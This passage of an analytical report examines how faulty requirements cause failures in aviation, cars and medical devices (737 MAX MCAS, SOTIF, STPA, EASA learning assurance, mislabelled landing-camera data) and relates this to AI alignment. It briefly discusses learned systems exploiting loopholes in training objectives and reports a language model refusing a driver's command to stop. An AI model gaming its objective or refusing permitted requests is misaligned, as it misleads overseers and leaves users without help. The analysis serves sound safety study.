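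None of these samples measures how well validation works, because none includes the requirement errors that engineers caught early. Suppose a project starts with 500 faulty requirements and 500 coding errors. Validation catches 490 of the faulty requirements, and verification catches 499 of the coding errors. Requirements then account for 10 of the 11 remaining errors, even though validation caught 98 percent of the faulty requirements. The share would be the same if the project had started with only 20 faulty requirements and validation had caught half of them. A high proportion of requirement errors among failures shows where the remaining danger is, but it can occur whether validation is good or bad.

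The categories are also less firm than the percentages suggest. DeSalvo and Fogarty classified the 777 incident as a missing requirement, while the National Research Council committee attributed it to a software flaw. In a NASA presentation, Prokop (2024) lists the Boeing 737 MAX among significant software failures, but notes that the list records how systems behaved and that the root causes may not all be software. The root causes of the 737 MAX failure lay mostly in what Boeing had required the software to do.

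### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose is high, the engine housings produce extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, so the pilot needs less force than the rules require to pull the nose up further. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps up and at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

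Boeing first wanted MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. That version could move the stabiliser by at most about 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where a control surface has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilot had trimmed against it, if the measured angle of attack was still too high.

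In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Certification standards allow a major condition to occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours and to result from a single failure, which they don't allow for a catastrophic condition. Boeing let MCAS act on the reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

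That classification depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing assumed that a crew would notice the nose going down, pull back, trim the aircraft and, if necessary, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It expected them to respond within about four seconds, in line with federal guidance. Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but according to a September 2019 NTSB report, it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser and not the sensor failure that might cause it. The pilots therefore didn't have to deal with the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that a false sensor reading would also set off.

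On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew faced several warnings at once. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

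Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in October 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond had followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Because of those assumptions, and an incomplete review of the other warnings a crew would face, MCAS's reliance on one sensor had met all certification requirements. A year later, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives disclosed that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and had called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing had this evidence against its assumption years before the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

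The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not adequately reviewed, updated or validated its design assumptions as MCAS expanded, and had not consistently updated the hazard assessment. The certification documents never presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete, integrated function. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 expansion, but that key certification engineers did not.

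Boeing also made an ordinary implementation error on the same aircraft. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed was required on every 737 MAX, but the supplier's software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display. The MCAS software, by contrast, did what Boeing had specified, but the requirements omitted a comparison of the two sensors and a limit on how far repeated activations could push the nose down.

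DeSalvo and Fogarty published their study three months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. They recommended validating assumptions about the environment and paying more attention to unexpected pilot actions. They also criticised ARP4754A because most of it treated every system as a new design, although most projects, including the 737 MAX, modify an old one. Their appendix reproduces a 2012 FAA directive about earlier 737s, on which an undetected error from a single radio altimeter channel could make the autothrottle reduce power too early during an approach. People in the industry knew about this kind of weakness, but no one stopped the MCAS requirement.

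### What changed afterwards

Boeing rewrote the requirement before the FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and a pilot can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which includes provisions aimed at the assumptions that failed on the 737 MAX. Manufacturers must now give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. The FAA must review and validate the human-factors assumptions behind a critical design feature before letting the manufacturer's staff approve it. For significant design changes, the law calls for safety assessments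 that consider multiple failures across the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times.

In 2023 the FAA published draft guidance on identifying the safety-critical information that manufacturers must disclose. In August 2024 it issued a new rule on system safety assessments, along with an advisory circular, AC 25.1309-1B, on how to comply. The rule restricts designs in which a hidden failure can leave an aircraft one more failure away from catastrophe. The Malaysian 777 flew for four years with a hidden failure of this general kind.

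These changes should make it harder for a manufacturer to leave a known assumption untested, or to expand a function without the right people at the regulator hearing about it. They will help less with assumptions that nobody realises they are making. It is too early to tell from accident figures whether the changes have improved requirements, because crashes caused by faulty requirements were already rare.

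### Does the safety record show that validation works?

The best reply to these cases is that very few of the tens of millions of airliner flights each year end in a fatal accident. If validation regularly let dangerous requirements through, one would expect more crashes. In 2007 the National Research Council committee found that avionics software had an excellent record, with remarkably few failures, and that many people in the field credited DO-178B for it.

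The accident record is good evidence that the whole system of design, certification and operation works, but weaker evidence that validation works, because many other things can keep a faulty requirement from causing a crash. Pilots often recover, as the crew of the Malaysian 777 did. The missing requirement on that aircraft had no visible effect until a second accelerometer failed, so for years an accident count would have shown no problem.

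It is also hard to tell which practices deserve the credit. The National Research Council committee cited a comparison of software certified to levels A and B that found no discernible difference in the number of remaining anomalies, many of them serious and related to safety. The committee suggested that the standard may work partly because of the culture around it, in which developers know that lives depend on their code, act cautiously and welcome criticism. A company that adopted the paperwork without the culture might not get the same results.

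Familiarity probably also explains a good deal. Most functions on a new airliner, such as braking, pressurisation and fuel warnings, have decades of service behind them. Accidents and complaints have exposed many of the faults in their requirements, and engineers have corrected them, as Airbus did with its landing logic after Warsaw. Slow change also helps by giving each correction time to reach the next design. Engineers who validate such a requirement are mostly checking something that airlines have already tried out. The Boeing specialists in DeSalvo and Fogarty's study saw the weakness in new and complicated systems, where nobody could be sure the requirements were complete.

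Service experience also builds up too slowly to show that a new function is safe. If a fleet flies *T* hours without a particular failure, the usual 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*T* per hour. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 per hour, the target for a major condition, takes 300,000 hours without the failure. The target for a catastrophic condition, one in a billion per hour, would take three billion hours, or decades of flying by all the world's airliners. The calculation also assumes that the function and the way people use it stay the same throughout.

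Boeing had already used a function called MCAS on the KC-46, a military tanker, but that version took readings from two sensors, while the 737 version relied on one. Service experience with the tanker was therefore poor evidence for the 737 version. Learned components raise the same issue. If a learned component takes over a familiar task under a long-used requirement, an assessor can treat the requirement's history as some evidence that it is correct. A new objective written by the component's developers has no such history, and a low accident rate on other aircraft is little reason to think the objective is right.

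## Searching for missing requirements: practice in cars and medical devices

A new function has no service record to support its requirements, so its makers have to look for faults in those requirements themselves. Carmakers have faced this problem since they began selling cars that brake and steer according to what a camera or radar detects. Their functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers harm from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a coding error, but not harm from a car that hits someone while doing exactly what its engineers specified. The companion standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) acknowledges that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". This is the correct-requirements assumption, and ISO 21448 is for functions where it may not hold.

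### Specifications as a source of harm

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Engineers who follow it look for technical limits, such as a camera that can't see far enough in fog, and for what ISO calls an "insufficiency of specification". This is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition on the road triggers it. In one of ISO's examples, a car can't handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it.

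The definition covers wrong specifications as well as incomplete ones. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents a method for SOTIF analysis, gives the example of a braking level that is inadequate for the situation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists a real case, the US recall of a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which is illegal. The system was Tesla's, and the cars had not malfunctioned, so the company had to change what it required them to do. It removed the behaviour with a software update in early 2022.

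Burton, Habli and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between intention and specification, which helps explain why missing requirements are common in automated driving. A human driver can follow a vague instruction such as "pull over when it is safe" because the driver knows not to stop on a level crossing or in front of a fire station. When software makes the decision, somebody has to write those exceptions down or convey them another way. A carmaker can narrow the gap by restricting the car to simpler roads. Burton and colleagues also connect the gap to the problems of deciding who is morally responsible for harm that nobody specified and who is legally liable for it.

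The semantic gap is easy to miss in ISO's vocabulary because ISO defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality", leaving no separate term for what people wanted. According to a note, the behaviour a developer specifies may differ from what a driver expects, even when it poses no unreasonable risk. Engineers can therefore meet the standard with a car that is safe but doesn't do what people wanted, such as a robotaxi that takes needlessly long routes. That is a sensible limit for a safety standard, but outer alignment also covers harmless mistakes about intent.

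### Shrinking the unknown hazardous area

SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into categories by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The numbering of the categories comes from the first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019).

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: keep it as large as possible | Area 2: improve the function or restrict its use |
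| **Unknown** | Area 4: no action needed | Area 3: search for these scenarios |

Engineers try to move scenarios out of Area 3 into Area 2, where they can do something about them, and then into Area 1. For a car that drives itself on freeways, the steps might go like this:

1. They specify what the car should do and its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which they design it.
2. They identify hazardous behaviours, such as entering a lane closed for roadworks, and decide how much risk is acceptable.
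3. They look for weaknesses in the specification or the technology, and for conditions that could expose them. Wind might have blown over the cones that close the lane.
4. They change the function, or restrict its use, for example by keeping the car off freeways with roadworks.
5. They test the known hazardous scenarios.
6. They search for unknown ones through simulation and long drives on varied roads. Anything they find joins Area 2, and they return to the specification.
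7. They judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for release, and keep watching for problems afterwards.

Monitoring after release became a full clause of the standard only in 2022. The 2019 edition sets no fixed target for the unknown area, only the goal of minimising it "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort".

This search works best for incomplete specifications, because a long drive can produce a situation that nobody listed. It works less well when a specification is wrong but the people who wrote it think it is fine. Tesla's engineers had set conditions for the rolling stops, such as no pedestrians or moving cars nearby. They considered the scenario known and not hazardous, so more driving would have produced more examples of what they had already approved. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), objected because it judged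 the behaviour against traffic law.

Objectives that a system can game get little direct attention. The closest case in ISO's draft standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), is a driver who deliberately tricks the car, for example with a substitute hand that fools the detector meant to check that the driver is holding the wheel. ISO excludes such tricks as "feature abuse". A learned system that finds a loophole in its objective differs because its maker built and trained it. Test drives could reveal the loophole, but engineers searching for unusual road conditions might overlook one that the system exploits on an ordinary street.

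### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Test drives are an expensive way to find a missing requirement that desk analysis could have found. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, gives analysts a structured way to look for such requirements. ISO's SOTIF standard has listed it as a usable method since the first edition. Like a functional hazard assessment, STPA starts from harm, but it also examines each controller's model of the world and where that model comes from.

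An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 suggests analysing the control action "pull over after a collision". A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. According to Koopman and Widen, it then lost track of her and pulled over with her underneath.

STPA has four steps. Analysts start by defining the losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the hazards include a car that moves while someone is under it and a car that blocks a live traffic lane. Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls the car and what information each controller gets back. It would include the driving software, the brakes and motors, the sensors, and the remote staff who can advise the car.

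In the third step they ask how the control action could be unsafe. STPA has four standard prompts for this.

| Prompt | Pulling over after a collision |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take the action | The car stays in a live lane and another vehicle hits it |
| The controller takes the action | The car drags a person who is underneath it |
| The timing or order is wrong | The car moves before anyone has checked where the person is |
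| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The car stops across two lanes, or keeps going although something is caught under it |

Finally, analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. The software might mistake a frontal collision for a light knock on the side, the sensors might have no view beneath the car, or the remote staff might be looking at an old image. Engineers can turn the results into requirements. For example, after touching a person, the car must stay still until someone has established where that person is. The table also shows that this requirement conflicts with the reasonable aim of clearing the lane, so somebody has to decide which takes priority.

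Cruise made a similar change after the accident, recalling 950 vehicles in November 2023 and altering the software so that cars would stay put after more kinds of collision. The fault was partly in performance, because the software had misclassified the impact, and partly in specification, because the software defaulted to pulling over too readily. According to Koopman and Widen, Cruise had presented the event as a freak accident that could not have been foreseen. They reply that moving before locating an injured pedestrian is "highly problematic" in any case. Still, such a table is much easier to fill in after an accident than before one.

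There is some evidence that STPA finds faults in advance. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson reports that a two-person team applied it to a US missile-defence system shortly before deployment. They found so many ways the system could launch a missile by accident that the agency in charge delayed deployment by six months. The account comes from the method's inventor, and nobody knows how many hazards the team missed.

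STPA deals well with incomplete requirements and fairly well with wrong ones, because analysts compare the control action with the losses people care about instead of with a higher-level requirement. Analysts could also treat a loophole in a training objective as one cause of an unsafe action, but they would have to think of the loophole first, and the learning algorithm may find one they didn't think of.

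### How much driving without a surprise is enough?

No desk analysis can show that the unknown hazardous area is nearly empty, so engineers also need evidence from driving. ISO 21448 separates the acceptance criterion, the level of risk that people will tolerate, from the validation target, the test result that supports it. A target might be a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Carmakers largely choose this number themselves. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, points out that the standard does not supply the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities, although the standard does suggest 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

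The limit of about 3/*T* for aircraft failures also gives a rough limit on how often a car meets new hazardous scenarios. If these encounters are independent and occur at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in *T* miles is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5 percent when λ*T* is about 3. If test drivers cover one million miles without such an encounter, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below three per million miles, or one every 333,000 miles.

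A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day, covers 600,000 miles daily. At that scale, a bound that sounds reassuring for a single car would still allow almost two new hazardous scenarios a day. To support a claim that the rate is below one per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate of deaths on US roads, the company would need to drive 300 million miles without encountering a new hazardous scenario.

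The bound also limits the combined rate of the remaining scenarios, not their number. A rate of three per million miles could come from a single scenario, which engineers would soon find and fix, or from 3,000 scenarios that each turn up once in a billion miles. In the second case, fixing any one of them would barely lower the rate.

Most test programmes do find new scenarios, and the Good–Turing estimate then approximates the rate of undiscovered scenarios as the number seen exactly once divided by the miles driven. If testers have found 20 hazardous scenarios in a million miles and seen 12 of them only once, they should expect about 12 more in the next million.

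As with aircraft, these figures hold only if conditions stay much the same. A million miles on dry roads in Arizona are weak evidence of how a car will handle snow, and a software update that fixes one hazardous scenario can create another. The figures also depend on someone recognising each hazardous scenario. If testers had judged Tesla's cars against Tesla's own specification, they would not have counted rolling stops as surprises, because the specification allowed them.

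### From a vehicle's requirements to a learned component's

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Engineers derive safety requirements for the learned component from several sources, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists shortcomings found during operation among them. If the component meets its requirements for only part of its input range, the engineers must also tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which can then change the specification.

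*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the process for a stop-sign detector. Hawkins derives three safety requirements from the tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and from assumptions about speed and braking. The component must correctly detect stop signs in 95 percent of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres, avoid false detections, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins then replaces all three with a single measure that developers can use, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90.

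Something can get lost at each step. The original concern was missing a whole sign, but the 95 percent requirement applies to frames. On its own, it could be met by a detector that recognises 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth. The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. Where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that it must avoid a false detection in more than 99 percent of frames, but a literal reader could take it to allow false detections in up to 99 percent of them.

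The single measure adds another risk, because a model with poor positions could still score well if its detection is good. Hawkins recognises this and asks developers to justify the claim that the threshold of 0.90 satisfies all three safety requirements. This checks the step from written requirements to a measure that a model can optimise, and it could catch a wrong or gameable measure before anyone relies on it.

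As Hawkins summarises ISO/PAS 8800, safety validation confirms that the AI system fulfils its allocated safety requirements once it is part of the vehicle. This does not extend to checking the vehicle's own requirements, and by DO-254's definitions it would be verification. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the related criticism that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into performance requirements for the component, and argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over.

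ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as an AI system's behaviour matching human values and "the expected human intent of the system", as quoted in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026). Feakins and colleagues found only a few short sections on value alignment in the standard. The suggested methods include adversarial testing, ethical frameworks and reward modelling, in which developers fit a reward to human judgements.

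Feakins and colleagues also tested four language models as interpreters of a driver's spoken commands, using 30 commands and an existing research program. When the driver asked the car to stop, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request, while the three newer models chose to stop. Refusing some requests is desirable in a chatbot, but here general-purpose training had produced behaviour unwanted in a car. The test was too small to show how often this happens. ISO marked *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) for revision in February 2026, according to its status listing, so the document's treatment of alignment may grow.

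### Medical devices: testing against the intended use

US law has long required manufacturers of most medical devices to carry out verification and validation separately. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the rules, which are in Part 820 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Until 2 February 2026, Part 820 required manufacturers to show that a device conformed to "defined user needs and intended uses", and to test production units under actual or simulated conditions of use. Since then, it has instead incorporated ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for device makers' quality systems.

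Design validation is separate from design verification. In validation, the manufacturer checks that the product can meet the requirements for its specified application or intended use. It must use representative products and finish before releasing the device to customers. ISO 13485 also requires manufacturers to determine requirements that the customer has not stated but the intended use makes necessary, as far as they are known. Few standards come closer to a duty to look for unwritten requirements, although "as far as they are known" limits what it can uncover.

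An infusion pump might be required to accept any rate from 0.1 to 999 millilitres an hour. A tester enters 10.0 and 100, the pump delivers both rates correctly, and it passes verification. During validation, a nurse in a noisy simulated ward misses the decimal point and enters 100 instead of 10.0. The pump has still met its requirement, but the manufacturer now knows that another requirement is needed, perhaps a confirmation step for unusually high rates.

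Laboratory studies support this approach. Lin, Vicente and Doyle (2001) had nurses program a pain-relief pump using its commercial interface and a redesigned one. The nurses made several errors entering the drug concentration with the commercial interface, some of which they never noticed, and none with the redesigned one. Before design controls became law, the FDA reviewed voluntary recalls from 1983 to 1989 and attributed about 44 percent of the quality problems behind them to design errors that such controls might have prevented. This helps explain why the FDA wanted the rule, but it isn't evidence of how well the rule has worked.

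Validation with real users can expose wrong or incomplete requirements, because users bring needs that the requirements document omits. It can also expose a gameable requirement if testers measure the intended outcome. For a device that learns to adjust insulin doses, testers would take blood samples as well as read the glucose sensor that the device was trained on. But a validation study covers a limited number of users for a limited time, so some faults will appear only in service.

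### Checking the safety case in service

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles published in April 2020, treats such discoveries as a normal part of safety work. Companies using it write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a given use. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the standard concentrates on the quality of the argument; it is not a test and does not prescribe technology. It also covers more kinds of loss than ISO 26262, including property damage.

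Companies then monitor the argument with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If a robotaxi company claims that its cars stop for school buses, it could measure the number of illegal passes per 10,000 encounters with a school bus. If the figure exceeds the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to correct its argument, its car or both. For rare events it may have to look at the whole fleet, because a single incident could be within the rate that the safety case allows.

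Leveson's *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program* proposes a similar use of indicators, based on the assumptions behind a system's safety. For example, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within about four seconds. An airline could have tested this assumption by measuring response times in its training simulators, and reported the results long before an accident.

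An indicator can reveal a wrong or incomplete requirement if it measures more than compliance with that requirement. Counting how often cars failed to stop at stop signs would have exposed Tesla's problem immediately. Counting how often they exceeded 5.6 mph there would not have, because it would only have checked the existing requirement. Broad measures such as collisions can reveal harm from causes nobody anticipated, but only after the harm has happened. Indicators can also reveal gaming if they measure something that the training objective did not. If developers later train the system to improve an indicator, they lose it as an independent check.

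Companies seldom publish their indicators, so most public evidence about in-service monitoring comes from regulators. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could pass stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. It told NHTSA that it had finished updating the affected vehicles on 17 November. A year later, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA is still investigating whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. An outside observer might not be able to tell whether a requirement was missing or the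 software failed to meet a correct one.

Later in November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. California had barred its cars from freeways days earlier, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that state officials told reporters three Waymo cars had driven into construction zones on separate occasions. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

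## Specifying a learned function under EASA learning assurance

Aviation has no finished standard for learned components comparable to ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, only a series of drafts. EASA is using one of these, *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 (March 2024), as the basis for binding rules. Level 1 covers systems that assist a person, and Level 2 covers systems that decide or act while a person oversees them. EASA calls the guidance provisional but can already apply it to individual certification projects.

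The guidance sets out learning assurance as a list of numbered tasks, which EASA calls "objectives". These are unrelated to training objectives. Objective DA-02, for instance, is to record what the learned component must do.

Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that helps pilots land by estimating the distance to the runway threshold, where the part of the runway usable for landing begins. Issue 02 includes a visual landing system among its use cases, but the details and figures here are invented.

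| Task | What the applicant does | Landing camera |
|---|---|---|
| DA-02 | Records the requirements that the wider system places on the learned component | Estimate the distance to the threshold to within 30 metres in at least 95 percent of images |
| DA-03 | Defines the component's operational design domain (ODD) | Daylight, visibility above 5 km, paved runways |
| DA-04 | Sets requirements for the data, including origin, accuracy and labelling | Annotators mark the four corners of the paved surface |
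| DA-05 | Sets requirements for processing the data before the model receives it | Crop each image to the area below the horizon |
| DA-07 | Validates all of these requirements | Experts review the ODD |
| DA-08, DA-09 | Passes derived requirements to system and safety engineers, and validates them | Safety engineers consider what the cropping might remove |

The process begins as it does for any other aircraft system, with requirements passed down from the aircraft to the component. For a learned component, though, examples and their labels specify much of what low-level requirements would specify in conventional software.

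### Setting the ODD

Each system has an operational domain, the conditions in which people will use it. The operational design domain (ODD) refines this for the learned component and can add details such as image brightness or blur from a vibrating camera. It can also exclude conditions in which the model does not perform well enough. EASA suggests that engineers could stop refining the ODD once the model meets certain performance requirements.

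Engineers can therefore adjust the specification to suit the product. This is reasonable if the rest of the system handles the conditions they exclude. If pilots will fly in light snow and the model doesn't work reliably in it, the system has to detect the snow and withhold the estimate. DA-02 includes requirements for monitoring the ODD and detecting unfamiliar inputs. But after enough exclusions, the camera could pass every test and still be unavailable on the approaches where pilots most want help.

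Researchers are trying to make this work more systematic. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes processes for specifying both domains and demonstrates them on a collision-avoidance system.

### Who checks that the requirements are right?

EASA considers requirements validation to be "covered by traditional system development methods" and gives ARP4754B as an example. DA-07 applies validation to everything in DA-02 to DA-05 and to the component's architecture. The only method EASA adds is a review of the ODD by experts in the surrounding system and in the learned component. They check whether the ODD's parameters are correct and complete, and determine what range each should have and how they depend on one another. They also consider conditions that are hard to quantify, such as weather or time of year, and check that the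 ODD is consistent with the functional requirements.

This review is well suited to finding incomplete requirements. A pilot might point out that a low sun will sometimes shine straight into the camera, or that rubber deposits hide the markings on busy runways. The older methods also suit the 30-metre accuracy requirement, because analysts can calculate how a 30-metre error affects a landing and test pilots can try it in a simulator.

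It is less clear who will question the instruction to mark the corners of the paved surface. DA-07 covers this instruction, because the DA-04 requirements include the labelling rules. But the review EASA describes concentrates on the ODD, and a guide for annotators looks more like office procedure than part of an aircraft's specification. The applicant may also contract out the labelling, as long as the applicant sets the quality required.

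The rules on derived requirements offer another chance. DA-08 keeps DO-178C's rule that system engineers and safety assessors must see these requirements, and under DA-09 the applicant must show that someone has validated them and assessed their effect on safety. EASA expects derived requirements to come from sources including the ODD, the data, the processing, the model's architecture and the training choices. But marking the corners of the runway seems to follow directly from "estimate the distance to the threshold", so the team may not recognise it as a derived requirement.

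If the experts leave a condition out of the ODD, later checks are likely to miss it too. To assess whether a data set is complete, EASA suggests dividing the range of each parameter into intervals and counting the examples in every combination. Six parameters with ten intervals each give a million combinations. Engineers can find the empty combinations and collect more images for them, but the counts won't show gaps in a seventh parameter that nobody listed.

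Conventional software had one more safeguard, since testers could find missing requirements by looking for code that their tests never ran. This helps little with a typical neural network, which performs the same calculations on every image, so a single test can execute all of its code.

EASA has also sponsored research on how applicants could meet its objectives. In the Machine Learning Application Approval project, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis spent two years looking for concrete means of compliance, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's notice about the project's final report. The project dealt with performance on new data, the completeness and representativeness of data sets, and robustness. These problems are important, but an engineer can solve all of them for a component whose requirements are wrong.

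### What EASA asks about the loss function

Under LM-02, the applicant records its choices about the model and how to train it, including the training objective. EASA asks for the choice of loss function and a description of how it relates to the performance metrics. This request concerns the gap between the written requirement and the training objective.

The link can fail even in a simple case. Suppose the company trains the landing camera to minimise the average squared error, and compares two models:

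- Model A is wrong by 25 metres on every image. Its average squared error is 625, and all its estimates are within 30 metres.
- Model B is wrong by 5 metres on 94 percent of images and by 80 metres on the other 6 percent. Its average squared error is about 408, and 94 percent of its estimates are within 30 metres.

The training objective favours model B, which fails the 95 percent requirement, over model A, which passes. An engineer who has to describe how the loss relates to the requirement should notice that the two can disagree. If the engineer misses this, LM-10 calls for testing the trained model against its requirements, which would show that model B fails. EASA's process thus gives two chances to catch a training objective that doesn't match the written requirement.

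Describing how the loss relates to the metric does not show that the metric is right. For example, "within 30 metres" treats errors in both directions alike. If the system reports the runway threshold as nearer than it is, a pilot who follows it will descend too early and could hit something short of the runway. The opposite error makes the pilot land too far along the runway. These errors may not be equally dangerous, and if they aren't, both the metric and the loss are incomplete.

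Safety engineers are well placed to notice this, and EASA's process involves them. The applicant has to feed the final test results back to the safety assessment and relate them to the metrics set there. EASA also lists LM-02 among the sources of derived requirements, so the choice of loss may have to go to the safety assessors too. Whether they object will depend on how well the applicant explains the choice, and they would learn very little from "mean squared error, a standard choice for regression".

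Metrics can also be gamed. EASA's list of use cases also includes detecting debris on runways. If one image in 200 contains debris, a model that never reports any is correct 99.5 percent of the time. Engineers know this loophole well, and a separate requirement for the share of debris the model must find removes it. A model that learns from a fixed set of labelled images also has fewer opportunities to game its objective than an agent that acts during training, because its outputs can't change its later training data.

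LM-13 comes closest to a search for loopholes, since it includes "adversarial" test cases that engineers do not derive from the requirements. EASA mentions optimisation tools that mimic an attacker looking for an input that will make the model fail. Such a tool still needs a definition of failure, which for most learned components comes from the labels.

### Labels as hidden requirements

In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledges that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. The French research project DEEL called this problem "specifiability" in its 2021 white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. Developers teach a model to recognise runways by showing it thousands of labelled examples rather than by writing a rule about pixels, so whoever labelled the images has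 decided what counts as a runway and where it begins.

Labels can come from measurement or from human judgement. A component that predicts an airliner's climb rate can learn from recorded climb rates, and a wrong label is a bad record. Issue 02 also lists a system that looks for damage in X-ray and ultrasonic images of aircraft parts. If inspectors supply its labels, the written requirement may be to detect damage, but the model learns to agree with the inspectors. It will learn to ignore any type of crack that they routinely overlook, and tests that use their labels will count this as correct.

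EASA's guidance on data accuracy lists annotation errors, especially from manual work, and errors from relying on a single source of data. EASA also asks for special attention to labels that serve as the "ground truth", the answers a model must match. But the applicant writes and reviews its own annotation requirements, then checks the labels against them. This check finds labels that break the requirements. If a requirement is wrong, labels that follow it will still pass, and more careful annotators will reproduce the error more consistently.

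### A landing camera that passes its tests

Many airports have a displaced threshold, which is a landing threshold some way down the runway from where the pavement begins. Aircraft must not touch down before it. The threshold is often displaced because buildings or trees stand close to the approach path.

The landing-camera company told its annotators to mark the corners of the paved surface. It labels each image with the distance to the nearer pair of corners. On most runways this is the distance to the threshold, but where the threshold is displaced by 300 metres, every label is 300 metres too short.

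The company tests its trained model on 10,000 images it kept out of training. Of these, 9,000 show ordinary runways and 1,000 show runways with a threshold displaced by 300 metres. On each type, the model comes within 30 metres of the label 97 percent of the time. The requirement is 95 percent, so the model passes.

| | Images | Within 30 m of the label | Within 30 m of the real threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
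| Ordinary runways | 9,000 | 8,730 | 8,730 |
| Displaced thresholds | 1,000 | 970 | About 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,700 (97%) | About 8,730 (87.3%) |

The component does not meet pilots' needs. A pilot who relied on it to fly a normal three-degree approach to one of the affected runways would be about 16 metres too low throughout, possibly over the obstacles that made the airport displace the threshold.

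The same thing can be written as a formula. Let *y*(*x*) be the true distance for image *x*. The label is then

label(*x*) = *y*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) + ε

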